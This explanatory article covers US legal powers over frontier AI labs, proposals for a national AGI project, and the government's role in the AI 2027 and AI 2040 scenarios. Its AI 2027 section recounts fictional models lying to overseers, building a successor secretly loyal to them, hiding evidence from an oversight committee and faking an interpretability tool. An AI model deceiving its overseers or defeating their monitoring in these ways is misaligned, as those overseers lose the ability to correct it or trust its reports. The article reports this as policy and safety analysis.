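# US government intervention in frontier AI labs: what AGI scenarios imagined and what happened in 2025–2026

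## What the US government can do to an AI company

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Meta and Microsoft also train large models. Training takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. It produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Labs are unusual to govern because their most valuable asset fits on a few hard drives, while the computers that produced it fill buildings.

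Several of these companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They then want to build superintelligence, which would be much better than the best humans at all intellectual work. The US government usually plays a large part in detailed scenarios of how AGI might arrive. Officials in these scenarios join a lab's management, seize data centres, merge rival companies or run AGI development as a state project. The government did intervene in 2025 and 2026, but in ways that only partly resemble the scenarios.

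A state might want control of an AI company for several reasons, the oldest of which is military. A model that can find flaws in software or help plan an operation is useful to an army, and an army that depends on it will want a say in the terms. The same abilities make the model's weights worth stealing, and a private company would struggle to keep out a foreign intelligence service on its own. Some people fear that a lab will lose control of a system more capable than its makers, and doubt that a firm racing its competitors would stop in time. Voters who expect AI to take their jobs may want the state to slow it down or claim part of the profits. Finally, a company that owned the first superintelligence could hold more power than an elected government, though a government that took over the company would hold the same power itself.

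### A ladder of intervention

The measures open to a government can be ranked, roughly, by how much of a company's freedom they take away.

| Rung | What happens | Legal power | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cooperation | The lab shares models or information and can stop when it likes | None needed | Any agency; for model testing, the Commerce Department |
| Purchase by contract | An agency buys the lab's services and bargains over the terms | Federal procurement law | The buying agency |
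| Duty to report | The lab must tell officials about its training runs, tests or security | Defense Production Act, Title VII | The president, who can delegate it |
| Restriction of release | The lab needs permission to offer a model, at least to some people | No general licensing law; export controls cover transfers to foreigners | The Commerce Department |
| Compelled supply | The lab must serve the government first, or take an order it would have refused | Defense Production Act, Title I | The president, and six Cabinet secretaries by delegation |
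| Part ownership | The government holds shares in the company | No general power; officials have relied on Defense Production Act, Title III | The president, and agency heads by delegation |
| Full operation | The government runs the company or its data centres | No general power since 1953 | Congress, by passing a new law |

A government can use a more severe power without first trying milder ones, and the order of severity is debatable in places. For example, a small non-voting stake may trouble a lab far less than a ban on its newest model. A power can also matter without being used. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, observes that the availability of a legal authority can be enough leverage to get a result through negotiation (cited in Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).

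### The Defense Production Act

Three of the seven rungs rely on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950, during the Korean War, and modelled on the War Powers Acts of the Second World War. The original act had seven titles and let the president requisition property, fix wages and prices, and force settlements in some labour disputes (Neenan and Nicastro, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2023). Congress let four titles lapse in 1953, including the one on requisition, so the DPA no longer lets a president take a factory or a data centre. Loose talk of "nationalising a lab under the DPA" tends to miss this. The act's definition of national defence has since expanded to include energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. AI is not on the list, but much of what a government might want from a lab would fit under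 one of those headings.

Title I lets the government compel companies to act. Its routine use is to attach a priority rating to an order, which the supplier must then fill before any unrated one. The Defense Department rates nearly every eligible contract, and a few programmes get a higher rating that outranks the ordinary one. Neenan and Nicastro add that a company is not liable for complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. These broader powers have been little tested. The government used them to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and Rozenshtein notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations used them to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. A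 company may refuse a rated order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use Title I against Anthropic, which raised the question of whether it could force a lab to hand over a model on the government's terms.

Title III lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production of things the country needs for defence. The Congressional Research Service, in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for DPA work since the 2020 fiscal year, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone. In October 2026 President Trump announced plans to spend up to $150 million on oil production, storage and logistics at refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department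 to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Purchases and subsidies above $50 million to fix a given shortfall normally need an act of Congress, but presidents can waive that requirement when the shortfall would severely impair national defence, and they do so fairly regularly.

Buying part of a company under Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) requires a broad reading of the law. In July 2025 the mining company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, putting the department in line to become its largest shareholder. The company cited section 303 of the DPA in its filings as the legal basis. That section lets the president "make provision" for several kinds of financial support, but its text does not mention shares.

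Title VII contains the act's definitions and several other powers. The president can approve voluntary agreements among companies, with some protection from antitrust law, which would matter if rival labs wanted to coordinate on safety or security. He can also keep a reserve of industry executives to call into government service, and demand whatever information he needs to administer the act. The Congressional Research Service puts the maximum fine for refusing to provide that information at $10,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

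Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done more than fifty times. Congress let it lapse as recently as October and November 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse, though work under existing ones continues. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A clause in a stopgap budget bill (Congressional Record, 2026) then moved it to December 11; GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* dates the signing to September 2. The same law funds the government until December 11, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on November 30 that Congress had not yet agreed on a successor to it.

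A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a longer renewal, a bill that would extend the act by five years. The bill would also limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, and keep any government stake bought under the act below 15 percent. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

### Export controls

Export law has no such expiry date. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of goods, software and technology that need a licence to be exported to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. The bureau can also notify a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence, without public rulemaking first. If a company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, this counts as an export to that person's home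 country, known as a "deemed export". Permanent residents and refugees are exempt. The rule affects AI labs strongly because many AI researchers are foreign citizens, and a control on a lab's technology can prevent them from working on it.

Until 2025, the US government applied export controls to AI chips, not models. Rules issued in October 2022 cut China off from the most advanced chips. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended the licensing requirements to the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department first used export law against finished models in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two.

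A company that objects has limited recourse. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the usual rules on public comment and from ordinary judicial review of agency action, so a challenge would probably have to rest on the Constitution. The nearest precedent is Daniel Bernstein's challenge in the 1990s to a requirement that he get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A district court agreed with him that software could be speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the machine-readable form, and that the case binds no court today. The paper argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which are the part a government would most want to restrict.

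### What an executive order can do

Presidents have made most US AI policy by executive order, which is an instruction to the executive branch. An order can tell agencies what to buy, what to test and how to use powers Congress has given them. It cannot create a crime, spend money Congress has not appropriated, or require a licence that no statute provides for.

The leading case dates from April 1952, when President Truman, facing a steel strike during the Korean War, ordered his commerce secretary to take over and run most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. The DPA still had its requisition title at the time, but the government thought the procedure too slow. A president who wanted to take over and run a lab today would have less statutory authority available. The Selective Service Act of 1948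 still lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but the provision covers "articles or materials", and it is far from clear that a trained model is either.

Courts have recently become stricter about how agencies use old statutes. Under the major questions doctrine, they expect Congress to clearly authorize any agency power of great economic or political weight. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court used this doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Mark and Scher conclude that a general licensing system for model releases would need new legislation. They expect such a system to survive a free-speech challenge if it had proper procedures. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

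### Federal policy before 2025

The Biden administration began with the weakest form of intervention, voluntary commitments with no penalty for breaking them. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers before release, let outsiders take part in the testing, and protect unreleased model weights. Eight more companies signed in September.

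On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the information-gathering power in Title VII of the Defense Production Act to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had probably taken about a fifth as many, so the threshold was meant for the next generation. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the weights and how they protected them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order did not let officials stop a training run or a release, but Republicans still attacked it as overreach.

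Testing stayed voluntary. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department, access to major models before and after release. The institute had a small staff and no power to block a release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. He didn't need a vote in Congress because Congress had never written the duty into law. The labs' voluntary testing agreements stayed in place.

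## Proposals for a national AGI project, 2024–2025

While official policy rested on voluntary testing, some people close to the labs expected the government to take charge of building AGI. They imagined a national project, a single effort that the state would run or direct, and usually compared it to the Manhattan Project. Some only predicted such a project, while others wanted Congress to fund it.

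### Aschenbrenner's forecast

OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, the company thought he had leaked sensitive information, while he said he had only asked outside experts to comment on a safety document. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays on where AI was heading. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside it, which gave him a financial stake in the subject.

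In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028, whoever was president. He expected AI to earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026, and AI agents to start automating software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028. Scientists, executives and officials would gradually agree that AGI was close. They might agree sooner after a frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems on its own, or after the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the labs. Then a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the project would produce superintelligence by about 2030.

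Aschenbrenner based this timing partly on the Covid pandemic. Officials were still playing down the virus in early March 2020, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his early research, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expected the government to be just as late and clumsy with AI. But Washington eventually acted in both cases, so they are weak evidence for his claim that the project is inevitable.

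Aschenbrenner suggested that the labs might work for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies. He did not think the state would need to confiscate anything; he expected the labs to agree to merge more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), much as they had agreed to the White House commitments of 2023. Once the danger had passed, they could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology to build the 707 airliner. He conceded that this would be an unusually private way to build a weapon of mass destruction, since the contractors who make parts for nuclear weapons never hold a finished one. He also suggested that the Senate should confirm the project's main officials.

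He thought security alone was nearly enough reason for a national project. He doubted that any private company could withstand an all-out Chinese intelligence effort without government vetting, monitoring and physical protection. If China stole the weights, the United States would have no lead, and American precautions would be pointless because China would decide how carefully to use the model. A secure lead would give the project time to slow down and fix safety problems. He thought competing labs would struggle to agree on such a delay, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow when the situation was changing every week.

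Aschenbrenner also argued that a chief executive with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He said courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders had long kept the American military in check, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was probably referring to OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. He admitted that a government project might not be competent either, but thought startups would be worse.

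### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Executive Summary*. The USCC defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence.

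The Commission asked Congress to authorize and fund multiyear executive-branch contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the higher priority rating under the Defense Production Act. This could delay parts for other defence programmes.

The recommendation gave no budget and did not say who would own the resulting model, who would command it or how to protect it. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the work would go through contracts and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project had also relied on contracts with industry, although the government owned its plants and an Army general ran it. When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks and said he would rather the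 American government had the technology than the Chinese government.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, made a similar proposal in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, which called for "moonshot" programmes modelled on efforts like the Manhattan Project.

### A more detailed design

In April 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI published a much fuller plan, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), with some passages blacked out. It drew on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Harris and Harris wanted the US government to prepare for a national project even if it never launched one.

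The government could not easily pay for the whole project. The largest data-centre companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending, and a secure project would cost significantly more per year. Harris and Harris therefore wanted private investors to keep funding the models' capabilities. In return, investors would profit from any models the project judged safe to sell, and perhaps receive tax breaks. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have little reason to fund. Its funding would need to last beyond the end of each fiscal year so that budget fights in Congress could not freeze the work. But the project would be under pressure to call a model safe, because it would need money from investors while deciding which models they could profit from.

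Harris and Harris thought that if one department took charge, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear non-proliferation. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they interviewed, some of them in government, doubted that the state could run frontier research day to day. Harris and Harris proposed a public-private partnership in which officials would supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command. For security, they wanted new data centres in remote areas and offensive operations against foreign spies and rival AI projects.

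Harris and Harris started from the nuclear chain of command in deciding who could use the AI. Commanders below the president have in some circumstances had authority to launch nuclear weapons, subject to extra checks, and a superintelligence project might also have to delegate some urgent decisions. But a person instructing an AI could ask for almost anything, whereas launching a missile involves only a few choices. Harris and Harris therefore wanted some way to check the instructions, and suggested that nobody should query a highly persuasive model alone. They also wanted the oversight team to talk directly to researchers, because lab insiders and officials had complained that company policy teams filtered what the government heard. They left many other questions open, including how many people should approve a major decision.

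### Would a national project provoke China?

In March 2025 Schmidt himself opposed an AGI Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a bid for superintelligence and global dominance would invite hostile countermeasures. They expected the major powers to settle into a standoff they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each state could sabotage a rival's AI project, for example with a cyberattack, and this threat would discourage all of them from seeking a monopoly. The three said they were describing this form of deterrence, not calling for attacks.

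Harris and Harris accepted much of this. Everyone they asked agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much energy to hide, so China would know about it from the start and try both to catch up and to disrupt it. Harris and Harris replied that a private lab close to superintelligence would face the same sabotage, probably after China had stolen its model. They also thought China was already racing. It had announced a one-trillion-yuan investment in AI infrastructure, worth about $275 billion after adjusting for local prices.

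That is a good answer to anyone who thinks private ownership would keep the labs out of the conflict, but it is a weaker defence of the rest of their plan, which called for the United States to delay China's progress and begin offensive operations on the first day. China could more easily tolerate a well-guarded American lab than a programme that was attacking Chinese labs. The Commission's talk of "racing" has a similar problem, because a rival would take it to mean that the goal is to reach AGI first.

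Deterrence through sabotage may not be very stable either. A government can easily detect a missile launch, but it may not know how close a rival's model is to superintelligence, or whether its sabotage has set the project back. An agreement to slow down would be safer if each side could check that the other was complying. Harris and Harris dismissed any deal based on trust, and judged that chips with tamper-proof monitoring and remote shutdown were still years away.

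### One project or several

Putting all Western AGI development into one organisation could also give too much power to whoever controls it. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought weighed this risk against the possible benefits in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they described as a rough research note.

A single project would remove most of the race between American companies, although regulation might also reduce it. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the labs' computing power could give the United States a larger lead, and therefore more time to pause when the technology became dangerous. But bureaucracy could slow the project down, and China might merge its own labs in response. Pausing might also be politically harder if the government had sold the project to the public as a way to beat China. The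 effect on security is mixed too, because one organisation would have fewer systems to defend but would attract earlier and more determined attacks.

Hadshar and Davidson were more confident that a merger would concentrate power. They argued that it would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise to notice wrongdoing, and no competitor to push the project into selling its best models to everyone else. The project would also be closer to the White House, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. These changes would make it easier for a small group to build AI that was secretly loyal to them and use it to seize power. For this reason, their best guess was that centralising would do more harm than good, though they were very unsure. They also thought that a well-designed project of either kind would be better than a badly designed one of the other.

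Aschenbrenner would say that private labs concentrate power too, and that democratic institutions have far more practice at restraining it. But he mostly compares an elected government with a single chief executive. Several competing companies under government supervision would be a more relevant alternative, because they could also check one another. He also trusts officers to refuse illegal orders, but that safeguard would disappear if AI replaced the soldiers and officials a president relies on. This could happen for the same reason he gave in a footnote about labs, where he observed that a chief executive planning a coup would not need employees' cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them.

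A merger isn't economically inevitable either. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. Rising costs may reduce the number of labs but still leave more than one. Hadshar and Davidson also suggested a compromise in which a central project would do only the initial training and safety testing. It would then have to share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access.

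### Brakes for a central project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposed seven ways to make a centralised project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether centralising was wise. She thought a president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to reserve so much computing power for the project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though she acknowledged doubts about whether this would work in practice.

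Under her plan, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run if they saw an extreme and imminent risk. They might have to justify the halt within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would decide whether to resume. The board would also vote before a new model's training began, after its initial training, before it was used inside the project, and before it received more access or computing power. Each time, the technical teams would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe and win a supermajority.

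This would be much stricter than one of the bodies Hastings-Woodhouse used as a model, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose recommendations the Energy Department can reject. She also admitted that nobody yet knows how to make a complete safety case for AI models much more advanced than today's, so the project would probably have to pause. A single project could at least apply one set of rules without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. The fear of China would remain, so she also wanted a separate team to develop ways to verify an international agreement.

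Her proposals do little to reduce the risk of a coup, which she left outside the scope of her paper. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe and, as far as possible, stay out of decisions about its strategic use. A model that reliably obeyed a would-be dictator could therefore pass every checkpoint.

### Soft nationalization

In *Soft Nationalization* (August 2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis predicted that the government would gradually gain control of the labs through contracts, rules and pressure rather than a single national project, and would take ownership only as a last resort. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI labs were closely tied to the rest of their businesses. Officials also tended to credit private competition for America's lead. Cheng and Katzke saw little reason for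 the government to take on the legal and political fight of buying or seizing a company if it could meet its national security goals without doing so.

Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen areas in which the government could gradually increase its control over AI labs. It could start by placing advisers in a lab, then set up a joint committee to run it, as the scenario *AI 2027* later imagined, and eventually appoint its executives. It could also take a minority stake, then a special share with a veto, and then a majority stake or full ownership. Cheng and Katzke described three hypothetical crises that could lead to such interventions. In the mildest, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of American researchers in 2027, and the US government restricts where key AI staff can work and travel. In the most severe, set in 2035, a biotech startup's AI makes it easy to design targeted viruses,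 and the government buys the whole company.

One reader objected that Cheng and Katzke were treating AI like a normal technology, and that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles. The reply was that control matters more than ownership, and that officials might take three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers. In the meantime, they would probably try milder measures, even if they ended up nationalising the labs. This reply is persuasive if AI advances slowly enough to give officials those years, but much less so if they first grasp the danger during a crisis.

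Aschenbrenner's forecast resembles soft nationalization in that he also expected the labs to remain companies and work under contract. The main difference is that he expected them to merge into one project within a few years, while Cheng and Katzke thought they would stay separate under growing pressure. His prediction is easier to test, because it fails if the merged project doesn't exist by the end of 2028. Soft nationalization covers so many measures, from reporting rules to a full buyout, that almost any government action could seem to confirm it. The soft nationalization forecast would be wrong if Washington left the labs alone as AI became more important to national security, or if it took one over without trying much else first.

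## The government's role in AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the best-known AGI scenario, in April 2025. In it, the US government gradually increases its control over the leading lab through contracts, as Cheng and Katzke expected, and then merges the labs into one project, as Aschenbrenner expected.

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. He wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Vice President JD Vance has read it, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, as it races a Chinese company called DeepCent. OpenBrain's models are called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on.

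AI 2027 was meant as a prediction. When it was published, its forecast had 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, though the median estimates behind it were somewhat later. In July 2025 the forecast was moved back by about a year and a half, so the order of events matters more than the dates.

### From contracts to a committee

In AI 2027, the Defense Department starts buying much more from OpenBrain in late 2026, including cyber work, data analysis and research. (In an earlier version, the department was only beginning to contract with the company then.) AI 2027 specifies in a footnote that the deal is an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from many of the usual procurement rules, and that it carries a DX rating, the higher priority level under the Defense Production Act (DPA). The AI Futures Project chose these details to be concrete and wasn't at all confident in them.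 The contract attracts little attention, but most of the government's later control over OpenBrain comes from adding terms to it.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2 by January 2027 and decides not to release it. About 200 of OpenBrain's staff and 50 government officials know what the model can do. Fifteen of the officials work at the White House and only five at the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI).

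In February 2027, OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute. It keeps them informed because the executive branch is almost the only body that could still stop it. AI 2027 argues that Congress and the courts would be too slow, too poorly informed, and too divided or deferential to the president. OpenBrain also hopes for favours, such as less red tape, federal preemption of state AI laws and perhaps measures to slow its competitors.

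Agent-2's hacking ability impresses the officials most, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain. Other cabinet officials think this is premature, but a staffer writes the president a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation. The president listens to tech industry advisers, who warn him not to "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and adds only security requirements to the contract. China steals the model soon afterwards, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team.

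In May the contract requires security clearances for everyone working on OpenBrain's models. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners and some employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers.

In July the other American labs realise they can't catch up and lobby for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain. They fail because OpenBrain already has the president's support. OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini. Outside testers get the model only a week before release. One of them trains it further on biological weapons data and finds that it can give amateurs frighteningly good instructions for making a weapon. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation, but it does not delay the release.

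By August, the White House understands that AI is doing most of the research at OpenBrain. Officials plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain if the United States risks losing its lead. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, compared with 10 percent for DeepCent. Officials also ask the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres, and agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system in case an AI goes rogue.

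The DPA probably would not allow the August plan, since it has long since lost its requisition power. Hastings-Woodhouse pointed to the president's remaining powers to compel contracts and control the distribution of materials, but neither clearly lets him give one company's data centres to its competitor. The AI Futures Project wrote that the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the other companies' chief executives resisted, but that the government might be able to win their cooperation by bringing them into the project.

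In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and safety researchers. The White House is worried about the model, job losses, and the power of a private company whose aims may differ from the country's. It expands the OpenBrain contract again, this time to create the Oversight Committee, a joint management committee of company leaders and government officials. It then tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control but now has proper oversight.

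The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but gives up after intense protests from employees. This is one of the less convincing moments in the story. By June most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute anything useful, so threatening to resign would give them little leverage. A government frightened enough to take part in managing the company could probably have ignored them.

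### The committee's two choices

In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee must decide what to do about Agent-4. Worried researchers want OpenBrain to stop using the model internally. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and better monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed. The committee votes six to four to continue in one ending and six to four to slow down in the other, so two members switching sides would change the result.

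In the race ending, OpenBrain makes superficial fixes and carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is secretly loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 can predict what evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure the members never see it. It also builds a fake tool for reading the model's thoughts, which passes every test but falsely shows the model to be harmless. The committee is delighted with Agent-5's progress and gives it more autonomy. China, now three months behind, offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the president sees no reason to stop while he is winning.

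Cabinet officials, military leaders and senior members of Congress then consult Agent-5 for hours a day, and the armed forces take humans out of many decisions because they think China is doing the same. The government waives regulations in special economic zones, where Agent-5 directs the construction of robot factories. In 2030 an AI that the American and Chinese models designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The officials on the committee had the authority to prevent this, but they relied on OpenBrain for information, and Agent-5 had designed much of the company's monitoring system.

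In the slowdown ending, the committee brings in several dozen outside researchers, who show that Agent-4 has been lying. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds a more transparent model. The new model speeds up AI research by a factor of only about 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and DeepCent begins to catch up.

In November 2027 the president negotiates with the heads of the other American labs, who want to keep their power and are much less confident than OpenBrain in its safety record. They agree to what the AI Futures Project calls a form of soft nationalization, in return for concessions such as a place in the new project. The president then uses the DPA to shut down the AGI projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total to 50 percent. American companies hold about 70 percent, but the part that OpenBrain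 doesn't get is too scattered, too hard to secure or too busy with critical work to move.

The labs' consent makes the merger more believable than the August plan. Their leaders don't sue, and they accept token payments for the computing power. But a chief executive who agreed to this would still answer to a board and shareholders, who would have good reason to sue over chips sold for almost nothing. The merger is also much harsher than most of what Cheng and Katzke meant by soft nationalization, since five companies lose their AGI businesses.

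The merger gives OpenBrain five times as much computing power as DeepCent. China fears it will never catch up, asks for a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. *AI 2027* cites the warning in *Superintelligence Strategy* at this point. In February 2028 the merged project's own AI lays out several options, including a compromise with China, and the president chooses to race for victory. The two countries sign a treaty later that year, after their AIs have secretly negotiated the real terms.

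### Who controls the superintelligence

After the merger, the Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. The AI should refuse to help with unapproved attempts to change future models' goals, and it must put the committee's formal orders above any individual leader's. Every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models, so nobody can secretly ask a superintelligence for help against the others.

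Some members are tempted to take over the world anyway, and the scenario describes how they might justify this to themselves. An executive might reason that the president will soon make the AIs loyal to him personally, so the company must act first. The president might look at the chief executive who controls the AIs and think, "Nobody voted for him." Nobody acts, partly because the plotters fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them.

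The shared logs protect committee members from one another, but they give the public much less protection from the committee, on which Congress and the courts have no seat. During the 2028 election, the committee decides how much help each candidate can get from the AI, which is the world's best political adviser. It gives both major parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because someone might leak a less fair arrangement. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AI. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and he wins the election.

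In its summary, the AI Futures Project writes that the superintelligence is loyal to senior OpenBrain and government officials, "giving them power over the fate of humanity". This committee happens to use its power mostly well. The project didn't think the arrangement could last, because people would eventually realise how much power the committee had and demand that it give that power up. If the committee was divided, some members might go to Congress, which could then gain control of the AI. Or the committee might use the AI to end democracy, probably for good. The project considered both outcomes plausible.

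### Why the authors expected this

AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis by playing governments, companies and other groups. More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of AI governance experts. The story was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then thrown away and started again. Tabletop exercises are good for finding moves that nobody had thought of, but they are weaker evidence of how likely a real president is to make them, especially if the players already share the designers' views about AI.

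AI 2027's political forecasts also rest on less research than its technical ones. AI 2027 has separate supplements on computing power, timelines, the speed of AI progress, AI goals and security, but none on how governments behave. It explains its political guesses mostly in footnotes, such as the one on why only the executive branch could stop OpenBrain. Congress does little in the story beyond issuing subpoenas and paying some relief to displaced workers. That may be a fair prediction for a crisis that lasts a few months, but if AI progress took several years longer, Congress would have more time to write laws.

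AI 2027 recommends neither of its endings. It treats slowing down as a better choice than racing, but does not endorse many of the other decisions in either branch. The race ending was written first because it seemed most plausible, and the slowdown ending came from a search for a more hopeful path from the same starting point. Even that path needed luck and optimistic assumptions about how easy it would be to make AI safe. AI 2027 says OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be aiming for something like it, and invites them to publish their own scenarios.

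### What the government does in AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story that, unlike *AI 2027*, describes the future the group recommends. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo and his colleagues test a policy by writing out in detail how it might work, a method they call "scenario scrutiny".

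*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains that the scenario deliberately has the United States make only good choices, while every other country behaves realistically, even if that means trying to cheat. The scenario is therefore more useful for judging whether the plan would survive Chinese cheating than whether an American president would adopt it. Alexander wrote a little of Plan A but isn't a listed co-author, and he speaks only for himself.

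According to the training company SmarterX, Congress first passes a fictional AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes little. After more alarming advances, the president concludes that he can't slow American labs without letting China overtake them, and proposes joint regulation. China agrees, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from a tie.

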